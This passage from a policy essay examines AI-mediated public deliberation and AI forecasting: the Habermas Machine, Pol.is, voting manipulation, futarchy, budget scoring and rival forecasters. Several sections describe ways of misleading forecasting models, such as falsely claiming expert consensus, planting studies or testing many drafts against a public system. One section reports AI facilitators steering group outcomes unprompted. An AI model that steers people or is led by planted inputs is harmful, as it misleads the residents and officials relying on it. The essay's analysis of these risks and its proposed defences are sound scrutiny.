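The researchers scored each message on criteria such as whether it gave reasons, respected opposing arguments and looked for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had answered the written questions. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The gain was larger, at 0.38, in groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups without opposing views showed no clear gain.

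The same language model served as the chatbot and marked the discussions, so it may have given higher marks to the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its marks against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages, which reduces but does not remove this worry. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, but those who had used the chatbot had made more of that change before the discussion began. The trial measured the quality of the discussion, and it is hard to say how much a somewhat better discussion improves a town's decisions.

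Even a good discussion leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied it by having 181 Americans vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and telling each participant that the decision had gone against them.

About half of the participants first saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and could hear recordings, collected by an AI interviewer, of those people describing relevant experiences. Compared with people who saw only the result, they reported much more trust in it (0.71 standard deviations) and a better understanding of how it came about (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to comply with it (0.34), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

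Those figures are for people the AI had not interviewed. Among those it had interviewed, trust increased by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. This is a concern for real deliberation, where the people who lose have usually contributed something.

The decisions were also invented. To make them believable, the researchers chose which people to display so that the crowd appeared to disagree with the viewer. The experiment therefore shows that hearing from opponents can make people trust an outcome, even one that somebody else arranged in advance. A council could use the same display honestly to explain a close vote, or a developer could use it to win acceptance for a plan that residents had no chance to change.

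### Agreement as a proxy

The Habermas Machine is itself a kind of optimiser. It optimises for how strongly people endorse a statement, which is a proxy for whatever makes an agreement worth having, such as mutual understanding or a plan people can live with.

Suppose the seven residents rate statements from 1 to 7. Each supporter gives the half-height tower 5, each waverer gives it 7 and each opponent gives it 3, for an average of 5. Everybody gives "The riverfront should benefit the whole town" 6. This statement has the higher average and also wins a vote between the two by 5 to 2, but the council still wouldn't know what to build.

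The machine seems to have avoided bland statements in small groups. A separate panel of 155 people judged its statements clearer and more informative than those by human mediators. Tessler and colleagues warn that the method might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in two more rounds. Residents could check how each statement had contributed to the next. But a resident with an unusual opinion would be only one of ten people at the first table, and if that table's statement left the opinion out, it might not be represented at all in the later rounds.

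Other critics object to making consensus the target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. A meeting at which residents discover that they disagree about something important may have gone well, even though it would lower their agreement score.

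Tessler and colleagues reply that a common statement can set out both what the group accepts and what it still disputes, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer if participants prefer such statements to merely pleasant ones. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that users in general may prefer validation to challenge and simplicity to nuance.

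### Finding agreement or writing it

AI can look for agreement without writing any statements. On the online platform Pol.is, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. Anyone can trace a selected statement back to the person who wrote it and the people who voted for it, so there is little risk that the software will misrepresent what they said.

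Pol.is can only find compromises that somebody has already proposed. If no resident thinks of a half-height tower, Pol.is will show that the town is split. The Habermas Machine could suggest that compromise from comments saying that some people want homes and others want sunlight. Pol.is also makes little use of people's reasons, though a compromise often has to be built from them.

Whoever controls the wording of an agreement can influence the result. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in the virtual assembly and found no significant link between how far the machine's statements leaned towards one side and how many people moved to that side, although they could have missed a modest effect. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators did steer the outcome, so a system can have this kind of influence even when it isn't instructed to favour anyone.

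The choice between the two approaches depends on how the town wants to use the result. A statement written by AI is poor evidence of what residents already think, because the drafting process may have changed their views. The AI's authorship matters less if the council wants a proposal that residents can amend and then vote on. Residents would have to vote on specific terms, such as the height of the tower, since nearly everyone can endorse a vague paragraph.

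### Gaming the mediator

The Habermas Machine relies on people saying what they really think, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who cares a lot about the outcome may get one they prefer by misstating their views.

How participants can exaggerate their views to sway a result depends on the method. Suppose a platform averages how many storeys five residents want, and they want 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 8. If the last resident asks for 32 instead, the average rises to 12, which is what that resident wanted. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models behaviour like this, with a penalty for misstating one's views that varies between platforms. The penalty is lower for an anonymous account than for a professional profile under one's own name. The privacy of the Habermas Machine may therefore let shy people be honest but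 also let others exaggerate without embarrassment.

Rankings block this trick, because nobody can rank a statement higher than first, but they allow others. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers any voting rule that chooses between at least three options without relying on chance. If every option can win and no single voter always decides, there will be some situation in which a voter gains by lying about their preferences.

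The riverfront vote shows how a small group can do this together. The three supporters want the full tower, but the half-height tower is winning. So they falsely rank the half-height tower last and put "no tower" second. Now the full tower beats no tower 5 to 2, no tower beats the half-height tower 5 to 2, and the half-height tower beats the full tower 4 to 3. When three options beat each other in a cycle like this, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest victory, so the full tower wins. The opponents can prevent this if they anticipate it, by ranking the half-height tower first so that it beats both other options 4 to 3.

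Such misreporting is harder to plan when a language model reads people's opinions and guesses their rankings. But a developer's supporter with a similar model could invent the opinions that other residents are likely to submit, have a program score a thousand versions of their own opinion, and send in the one that moves the statement furthest. Tessler and colleagues call for research on how likely such misreporting is and how to detect it. There seems to be no published experiment yet on how often people do it when the stakes are real.

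### Who would take part

An AI mediator can only help people who agree to use one. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. When AI did the task, respondents rated their interest in taking part 0.30 points lower (the standard deviation of answers was 1.98) and the expected quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower (standard deviation 1.29).

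These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, and respondents were reacting to descriptions. People who have used AI facilitators tend to like them, as the charity experiment found. But everyone in that experiment had already signed up, while someone invited to a citizens' assembly must decide from the description alone.

The reluctance was also concentrated among people who thought AI risky. Those who saw it as beneficial were about equally willing to join either kind of discussion. An assembly that advertised its AI mediator could therefore attract too few sceptics, and agreement among the people who came would be a worse guide to what the whole town would accept. Respondents did not mind AI checking facts, but they particularly disliked having it summarise and organise their arguments, which researchers tend to regard as its most promising use.

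A longer-term worry is that people will get out of practice at reasoning for themselves. Li and colleagues mention research that links reliance on AI to people doing less of their own reasoning, so they had their chatbot ask questions rather than supply arguments. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because however fast the mediator is, people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This would save residents a lot of time, but Enríquez and colleagues think it would also lose much of the benefit, because people develop empathy and change their minds by deliberating themselves.

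Some of that is already missing when people communicate only through a mediator. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives participants little chance to build trust in one another. That trust may matter later if the town has to carry out a plan some of them dislike. Nobody has yet followed people through years of AI-assisted deliberation to see whether they become worse at deliberating without it.

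### From a statement to a decision

The groups in the charity experiment made a real but small decision about how to divide $7,200. The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly had no power over asylum policy, and Fulay and colleagues invented the minimum wage decision in their study.

A trial in the London borough of Camden is closer to government. The think tank Demos is running it with the council and other partners as part of a €1 million project called Waves. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Forty-one of them, selected at random to reflect the borough's population, then discussed the subject in three online sessions. The organisers planned to show their ideas to the wider public, then ask the 41 for conclusions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes participants bonding, especially when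 they could see each other's faces. The project had not yet given the council conclusions to act on.

Most researchers in the field don't want AI to make the decisions. Tessler and colleagues intend the Habermas Machine to produce proposals that people can reject, and Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models separate from formal decision-making. These limits protect residents from an AI mediator's mistakes. They also leave a council free to approve the full tower despite the residents' statement, whereas a developer who buys a forecast can act on it the same day.

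Public deliberation can change binding rules, although Tessler and colleagues' example did not involve an AI mediator. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question whether the system for allocating donated kidneys was fair, for instance to older patients. Over 20 years, several rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and other people affected led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. An AI could have summarised the comments and drafted compromises in minutes, but it is unclear how much of that time was spent on reading and drafting, and how much on getting people to accept that somebody would have to wait longer for a kidney.

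## Designs that would give the public more of the benefit

A council that uses AI to speed up its debates may still fall behind a property developer who can act on a forecast the same day. Several proposals aim to change that, from free public forecasts to new rules for markets, but most also produce something the developer can use. So a design improves the public's relative position only if it raises the public's ability to get what it wants by a larger factor than that of optimisers who can use the same output.

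Suppose the town and the developer are equally well prepared, at 30 each, and win six disputed points apiece. The town then opens a free forecasting service, which raises its own preparation to 36:

| What the developer had before | Developer's preparation afterwards | Points the town wins, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The same forecasts, bought privately | 30 | 6.5 |
| No forecasts, and it gains as much as the town | 36 | 6 |
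| No forecasts, and it uses them better than the town | 45 | 5.3 |

The same service may fail the test if the firm involved is small and clever and doesn't already pay for good forecasts, even though it passes when the firm is large and does. The subject of the forecast matters too. Residents gain more than the developer from a forecast of how many jobs the tower will bring, because the developer has probably worked that out already, but a forecast of the lowest price the council would accept for its land mostly helps the developer.

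A service that fails this test may still be worth having. Nobody would refuse free flood warnings because a developer reads them as well.

### Free forecasts on questions the public chooses

A town could let residents propose questions, pay for a forecast on any question that 200 people sign, and publish the answer with its reasoning and sources. At $8 per forecast, 500 questions a year would cost $4,000. Bright Line Watch has a similar public page of AI forecasts, but political scientists run it.

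Getting anyone in power to read the answers is harder. American intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts for years, but no office was responsible for putting them into reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a simple formal process for policymakers to request forecasts, followed by a review of how the forecasts influenced their decisions. A council could use the same process for residents' questions and require a written reply to each forecast, even if only to state that the forecast changed nothing.

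An optimiser could exploit the service by flooding it with its own questions. Optimism, an organisation that runs a network for cryptocurrency apps, opened a forecasting contest to the public in 2025. It had to remove 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters, according to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. A town can check signatures against the electoral roll, which an online contest can't. It is harder to stop a developer from reading the list of questions to learn what worries residents most.

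### Forecasts attached to bills

American lawmakers already get a forecast of most bills' effects, mainly on the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2022), Congress generally relies on estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a joint tax committee to decide whether a bill complies with its budget rules. An unfavourable estimate can therefore stop a bill from passing. Waiting for an estimate can also delay a bill. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites complaints from both chambers in 2023 that this was holding up a farm bill.

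The Netherlands does something similar for elections. Its economic planning bureau, CPB, calculates how party manifestos would affect the budget and the economy. Eight parties volunteered for the 2023 edition, *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (CPB, 2023). Canada's parliamentary budget office tried the idea in 2019. CPB (2019) reports that Jason Jacques, who worked on it, had expected it to interest only the parties and was stunned by the public attention. He thought it improved the debate because people spent less time arguing over the figures.

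Politicians soon learn to write bills to get a good official score. National Affairs' *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* gives the example of CLASS, a long-term care insurance programme that its backers attached to Barack Obama's health reform. People would have paid premiums for five years before anyone could claim, but the score covered only the first ten years. To see how the delay improves the score, suppose a programme collects $10 billion a year from the start and pays out $15 billion a year from the sixth year. It saves $25 billion in its first decade and costs $50 billion in its second. *The Congressional Budget Office and the Demand for Pseudoscience* says that the tax cuts of 2001 were also designed to game the score, so both parties have done this.

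In the Netherlands, parties are tempted to pick measures that do well on CPB's published indicators, and its analysis of their manifestos may exclude new ideas because nobody can say what they would save. The Irish Times' *The price of going Dutch on election manifestos* sets these faults against the benefit of making parties turn their promises into concrete measures that add up. But Coen Teulings, a former head of CPB, complained in 2023 that many manifestos were still unrealistic (DutchNews.nl, 2023).

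Some scoring rules contain hidden choices about values. By design, official American estimates generally leave out a bill's effects on productivity and output (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams 2024). The score for a bill to fund research therefore includes its cost but not any growth that follows. Levy argues in the Yale Law Journal that the rules also force the CBO to score enforcement spending inaccurately, where more money would produce net savings.

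AI could extend such forecasts beyond budgets, to questions like whether a reading programme would raise test scores. The best evidence comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked how large the effects would be, using only papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, which offer a rare chance to check conditional forecasts because they measure outcomes both with and without a policy.

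The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100. Always guessing the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The mean errors were closer, at 0.098 and 0.122, because both methods had large errors on a few papers. The model's improvement on this crude guess is useful, but Vivalt didn't have human experts answer the same questions. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, so legislators who want a good forecast may have to write a more detailed bill.

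A lobbyist could also influence the forecast through the material that comes with a bill. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four older models on about 40 published policy evaluations. In the 26 cases where a model had to say whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, accuracy was 72% with a plain question. It dropped to 34% when the question falsely claimed that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. The choice of model matters a great deal, since across all the ways of asking, the best model, GPT-5.2, got 94% of these cases right and the worst got 52%. The models had probably read about these well-known studies, which should have made them harder to mislead.

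If the forecasting system is public, a lobbyist can run a thousand drafts through it and submit the one with the best score. Keeping the system secret would stop that but would also stop residents from checking it. A better defence is to have people or a different system re-examine any bill that scores surprisingly well.

### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using forecasts to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could start from GDP and include health, leisure or inequality. Traders would then bet on what that measure will be if a policy is adopted and if it is rejected. Bets about the option not chosen would be refunded. If market prices showed that traders clearly expected the policy to raise welfare, it would become law.

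This division of labour is attractive for a public that knows what it wants. The representatives set the values when they decide how much leisure is worth in GDP, and the traders, who are optimisers, have to work towards that goal to make money. But the design assumes that the measure is a good proxy for what the public wants, and that the prices show what the policy would do.

The second assumption may fail even if the traders are perfectly rational. Suppose a town's welfare index will be 70 in a boom and 50 in a slump, with equal chances, and a riverfront tower would lower it by 2 either way. The council approves towers 80% of the time in a boom and 20% of the time in a slump. Approval is therefore a sign of a boom:

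Expected index if the council approves: 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64

Expected index if it doesn't: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The market correctly gives approval a ten-point advantage, even though the tower does harm. This is Dynomight's central objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A conditional price reflects what to expect if we learn that the council approved the tower, but the council needs to know what approving it would cause.

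Dynomight argues that letting the market decide doesn't solve this, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. Whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes is flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Anyone who bought contracts on the other coin gets a refund. A is the better choice, but a trader who expects to learn which way B lands before the close should pay more for B. If B turns out to be the heads coin, a trader who paid 90 cents gains 10 cents. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, nobody will flip it, and the trader gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid B far above A, though the prices were right by the close, after B's result had been revealed.

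Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts both the example and the result. He replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and before somebody decides. A council could avoid it by announcing the date of its vote, deciding as soon as trading closes, and letting people who know its plans trade. If it doesn't know when it will be ready, it can include waiting as one of the options. This looks workable for a planning decision with a fixed date, but it works less well when the council knows something that it can't reveal and that its staff can't legally trade on.

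A trader can also profit from a bad decision without lying. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a proof of this by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. For example, a market gives a tower a 40% chance of paying for itself and a park a 70% chance. The town will build the one with the higher final market estimate, and traders earn money according to how much they improve the Brier score. One trader knows that the true chances are 75% for the tower and 80% for the park.

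| What the trader does | What the town builds | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects both prices | Park (80%) | (0.80 − 0.70)² = 0.01 |
| Corrects only the tower's price | Tower (75%) | (0.75 − 0.40)² = 0.1225 |

The trader earns twelve times as much by keeping quiet about the park. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains the known remedy, which is to leave some of the choice to chance. If the town builds the lower-priced option 5% of the time, and pays out 20 times as much when it does, a trader can expect to earn the full amount for correcting either price, even that of the option the town is unlikely to build. But one project in 20 would then be the option that traders expected to be worse. That is tolerable for small grants but hard to defend when the project is a tower.

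Optimism's contest tested futarchy at about that scale. The market and an ordinary grants council each picked five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 of the organisation's tokens, with the aim of attracting deposits to the network. Two projects were picked by both. After 84 days, the market's choices had attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's. Nearly all of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The market also picked the worst performer.

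The market's forecasts were far too high, totalling about $239 million for the five winners against an actual figure of roughly $31 million. Traders used play money, so they lost nothing by exaggerating, and projects had a reason to talk up their own prospects. Some participants on the council side, speaking only for themselves, called the trial a poor comparison because they had seen little more than a list of names. Optimism answered that the council had been free to gather information as usual. The trial is fairly good evidence against using play-money markets for numerical forecasts, but only weak evidence that a market can rank options about as well as a committee.

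A developer could also move the price cheaply, since few people would trade in a town's market. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research in which manipulators made prices more accurate, because they attracted informed traders who profited from correcting the prices. This only works if informed traders think a market is worth their time, and called-off bets make it less worthwhile. AI traders may help, since they can research a small market for a few dollars.

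### Rival forecasters

A town could instead pay for two forecasts. The developer and the residents' association would each appoint a forecaster, with equal public budgets, and both forecasters would answer the same questions. If both say the tower would cut rents by 2–3%, residents can stop arguing about rents. If one predicts a 1% rise in traffic and the other 15%, residents know to ask about traffic next. Forethought suggests something similar for governments, in which groups with different political affiliations train their own truth-seeking AIs and see how far their answers agree.

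Agreement is weaker evidence if both sides use the same model. Asking every question ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive ones among the 26 cases only from 69% to 72%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. The association would do better to choose a system from a different company.

Publishing each forecaster's record should discourage exaggeration, but it won't prevent a single well-timed lie. Suppose the developer's forecaster answers 200 questions honestly, then says 10% on the one that will decide the vote while believing 60%. The expected penalty for lying is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, which worsens the forecaster's average by about 0.001, too little for anyone to notice. Residents should look at a forecaster's reasoning on the decisive question, however good its record is.

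By the tilt test, this design helps the side that couldn't have paid for its own forecaster. The benefit disappears if the developer can add to its budget and the association can't.

### Forecasting for regulators and oppositions

Congress was once in the same position as the residents. Before it created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, the president's budget was the only comprehensive plan, and Joyce (2024) describes how this gave the president's budget outsized influence. Congress also had a technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, until Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it.

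AI forecasting should give the public more of the benefit when a public body uses it to predict what an optimiser will do. Before banning prices based on browsing history, a regulator could forecast what shops would use instead. If the answer is location and battery level, the regulator can write a general rule at the start and save two years. A shop that reads the same forecast learns little, because it already knows its own plans. It may pick up a few ideas from its rivals, though, so the regulator should keep the details private until it publishes the rule.

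The argument for publicly funding opposition parties' forecasts is that a government already has ministries full of analysts. CPB's service gives a small party the same calculations as the prime minister's party. But a party is partly an optimiser, and its campaign office could use the forecasts to find the attack that would win the most votes. The money could go to parliamentary staff on condition that they publish the forecasts, though staff and campaigners talk to each other.

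Public bodies need expertise to use the AI they buy. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that parliaments and local governments mostly lack people who can evaluate such tools. They write loose specifications, which vendors interpret as they like, and often waive their right to audit the results. AI can also add to their work. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, congressional offices now draft bills with chatbots, and the lawyers who check these bills reportedly spend longer correcting them than they would have spent writing them.

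### Taking away the reward for speed

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for share trading in 2015. An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time, so when news makes a $10.00 share worth $10.05, the first trader to react can buy it at the old price. A batch auction collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at one price. If two traders have seen the news, they bid against each other until the price reaches $10.05, and the seller gets the five cents.

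If auctions were held every tenth of a second, being a ten-thousandth of a second faster would help only when news came in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is a thousandth of the time. Traders would therefore have much less reason to pay for speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the advantage of speed would cut trading costs by 17%, which suggests how much investors could gain.

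Batching does not reduce the advantage of a trader who has a better forecast than everyone else, because that trader has no rival to bid against and can still buy cheaply in an auction. But as AI forecasts become common, more of the advantage may come from acting on them first, and batching would then matter more.

The political version is a waiting period. If the town publishes a plan for the riverfront and accepts no offers for nearby land for 60 days, owners have time to find out what their houses may be worth. The delay reduces the faster side's advantage, and the slower side loses little. But it also gives a campaign 60 more days to talk to voters, and it is no use in an emergency.

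### An assembly decides on a congestion charge

Forecasts may suit a citizens' assembly especially well, because its members have time to question them and don't have to win an election. Weinberg expects AI to narrow the gap between experts and ordinary participants, for instance by explaining technical documents during a session. He also warns that material tailored to each person could leave members arguing from different facts. An assembly should therefore give all its members the same forecasts.

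Suppose a city asks 60 residents, chosen by lottery, whether to charge drivers $5 to enter the centre on weekdays. Each member first writes down a prediction that would change their mind. One would oppose the charge if it cost shops more than 3% of their sales, and another would support it if buses got faster. The assembly then votes for the ten most useful questions. This vote is the first step that depends on members' values, because nobody will forecast the effect on night-shift cleaners unless a member thinks to ask about it. Interest groups could also game the choice of questions, as a retailers' group would by pushing for the sales question to cover only the first month, when shoppers are still getting used to the charge.

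Staff settle the details, such as which cameras count the vehicles. Two forecasters, one chosen by a motorists' group and one by bus passengers, then predict what would happen with and without the charge, assuming the same economy in both cases. Suppose that they roughly agree:

| A year after the start | Without the charge | With the charge | 80% range with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering each weekday | 50,000 | 42,000 | 38,000–46,000 |
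| Travel time saved per year | None | 1 million hours | 0.5–1.5 million hours |
| Shops' sales compared with today | +1% | 0% | −4% to +4% |
| Drivers' payments per year | None | $52.5 million | $47.5–57.5 million |

The charge deters 8,000 trips a day. Each was worth up to $5 more to the driver than it cost, or about $2.50 on average, so these drivers lose $5 million over 250 weekdays. Cameras and staff cost another $10 million. The $52.5 million moves from drivers to the council, so it isn't a loss to the city as a whole. The charge therefore breaks even if an hour of people's time is worth $15, and a member should vote for it only if they value an hour at more than that. At the ends of the forecast range, the break-even value is $30 or $10.

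The assembly's members would have to judge for themselves whether an hour of a banker's time should count for more than an hour of a cleaner's, and whether it is fair for a cleaner who has to drive in before the buses start to pay $1,250 a year, because forecasters can't settle either question. The members might recommend an exemption, but they would then need new forecasts, because exemptions bring back some of the traffic.

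A car park company with a lot to lose could plant studies for the forecasting systems to find, or get a claim into the briefing pack that analysts agree such charges don't work. Staff can guard against this by running the forecasts with and without each interested group's material and publishing both sets of results.

The assembly recommends a one-year trial of the charge, like the seven-month one Stockholm held in 2006 before a referendum. It decides in advance that the charge will stay if traffic falls by at least 10% and shops lose no more than 3% of their sales. A council that wants to keep the charge could meet the traffic target by scheduling roadworks in the centre. An outside statistics office should measure traffic and sales.

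When the year is over, the city can check the forecasts made for a charge but not the ones made for no charge. If traffic drops to the forecast 42,000 during a recession, the charge may still have done very little. Comparing the city with similar ones and switching the charge off in a few randomly chosen weeks would both help show its effect. With ten questions, about eight outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. If the ranges were sound and the questions independent, five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time, but a recession could push several outside their ranges at once. The city should publish the results either way, because the next assembly will want to know whose forecasts to trust.

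### The case against intervening

These designs may be unnecessary, in which case governments should make their data public and leave the rest to whoever is interested. A residents' association can already buy forecasts on ten questions like the assembly's for $80, without waiting for the council to set up a service. Prices will probably keep falling, and a general-purpose chatbot may soon provide such forecasts for free. This approach would do a lot for people who are already organised but less for the cleaner, and cheap forecasts don't oblige a council to answer anybody.

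Public bodies can also end up serving the interests they were meant to balance. A forecasting office would depend on a few AI companies for its tools and on politicians for its budget. Politicians can cut off advice they don't want, as Congress did when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment. Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and the tool's position then makes it hard to replace. Official endorsement would make that more likely. Forethought proposes open tools that outsiders can audit, but these would help only if some outsiders have the skill and money to audit them.

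A third danger is that an official forecast crowds out better ones. According to the Commonwealth Fund, the CBO substantially underestimated the savings from three large health reforms, in the 1980s, the 1990s and 2003. One reason is that it wants strong historical evidence before it counts a saving, and such evidence is hard to find for a new combination of measures. Economists also complain that the CBO assumes federal investments earn half as much as private ones, according to The American Prospect. The magazine says the CBO's forecasts shape policy whether or not they are accurate. Anyone may publish a rival estimate, but Congress's budget rules give the official one a weight that rivals lack.

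This objection is strongest against forecasts with legal force, such as budget scores and futarchy's prices. It hardly applies to a free service that publishes its reasoning next to other people's forecasts. A town that wants the benefits of an official forecast could require its council to read one before voting, but leave the council free to explain why it prefers a different forecast.
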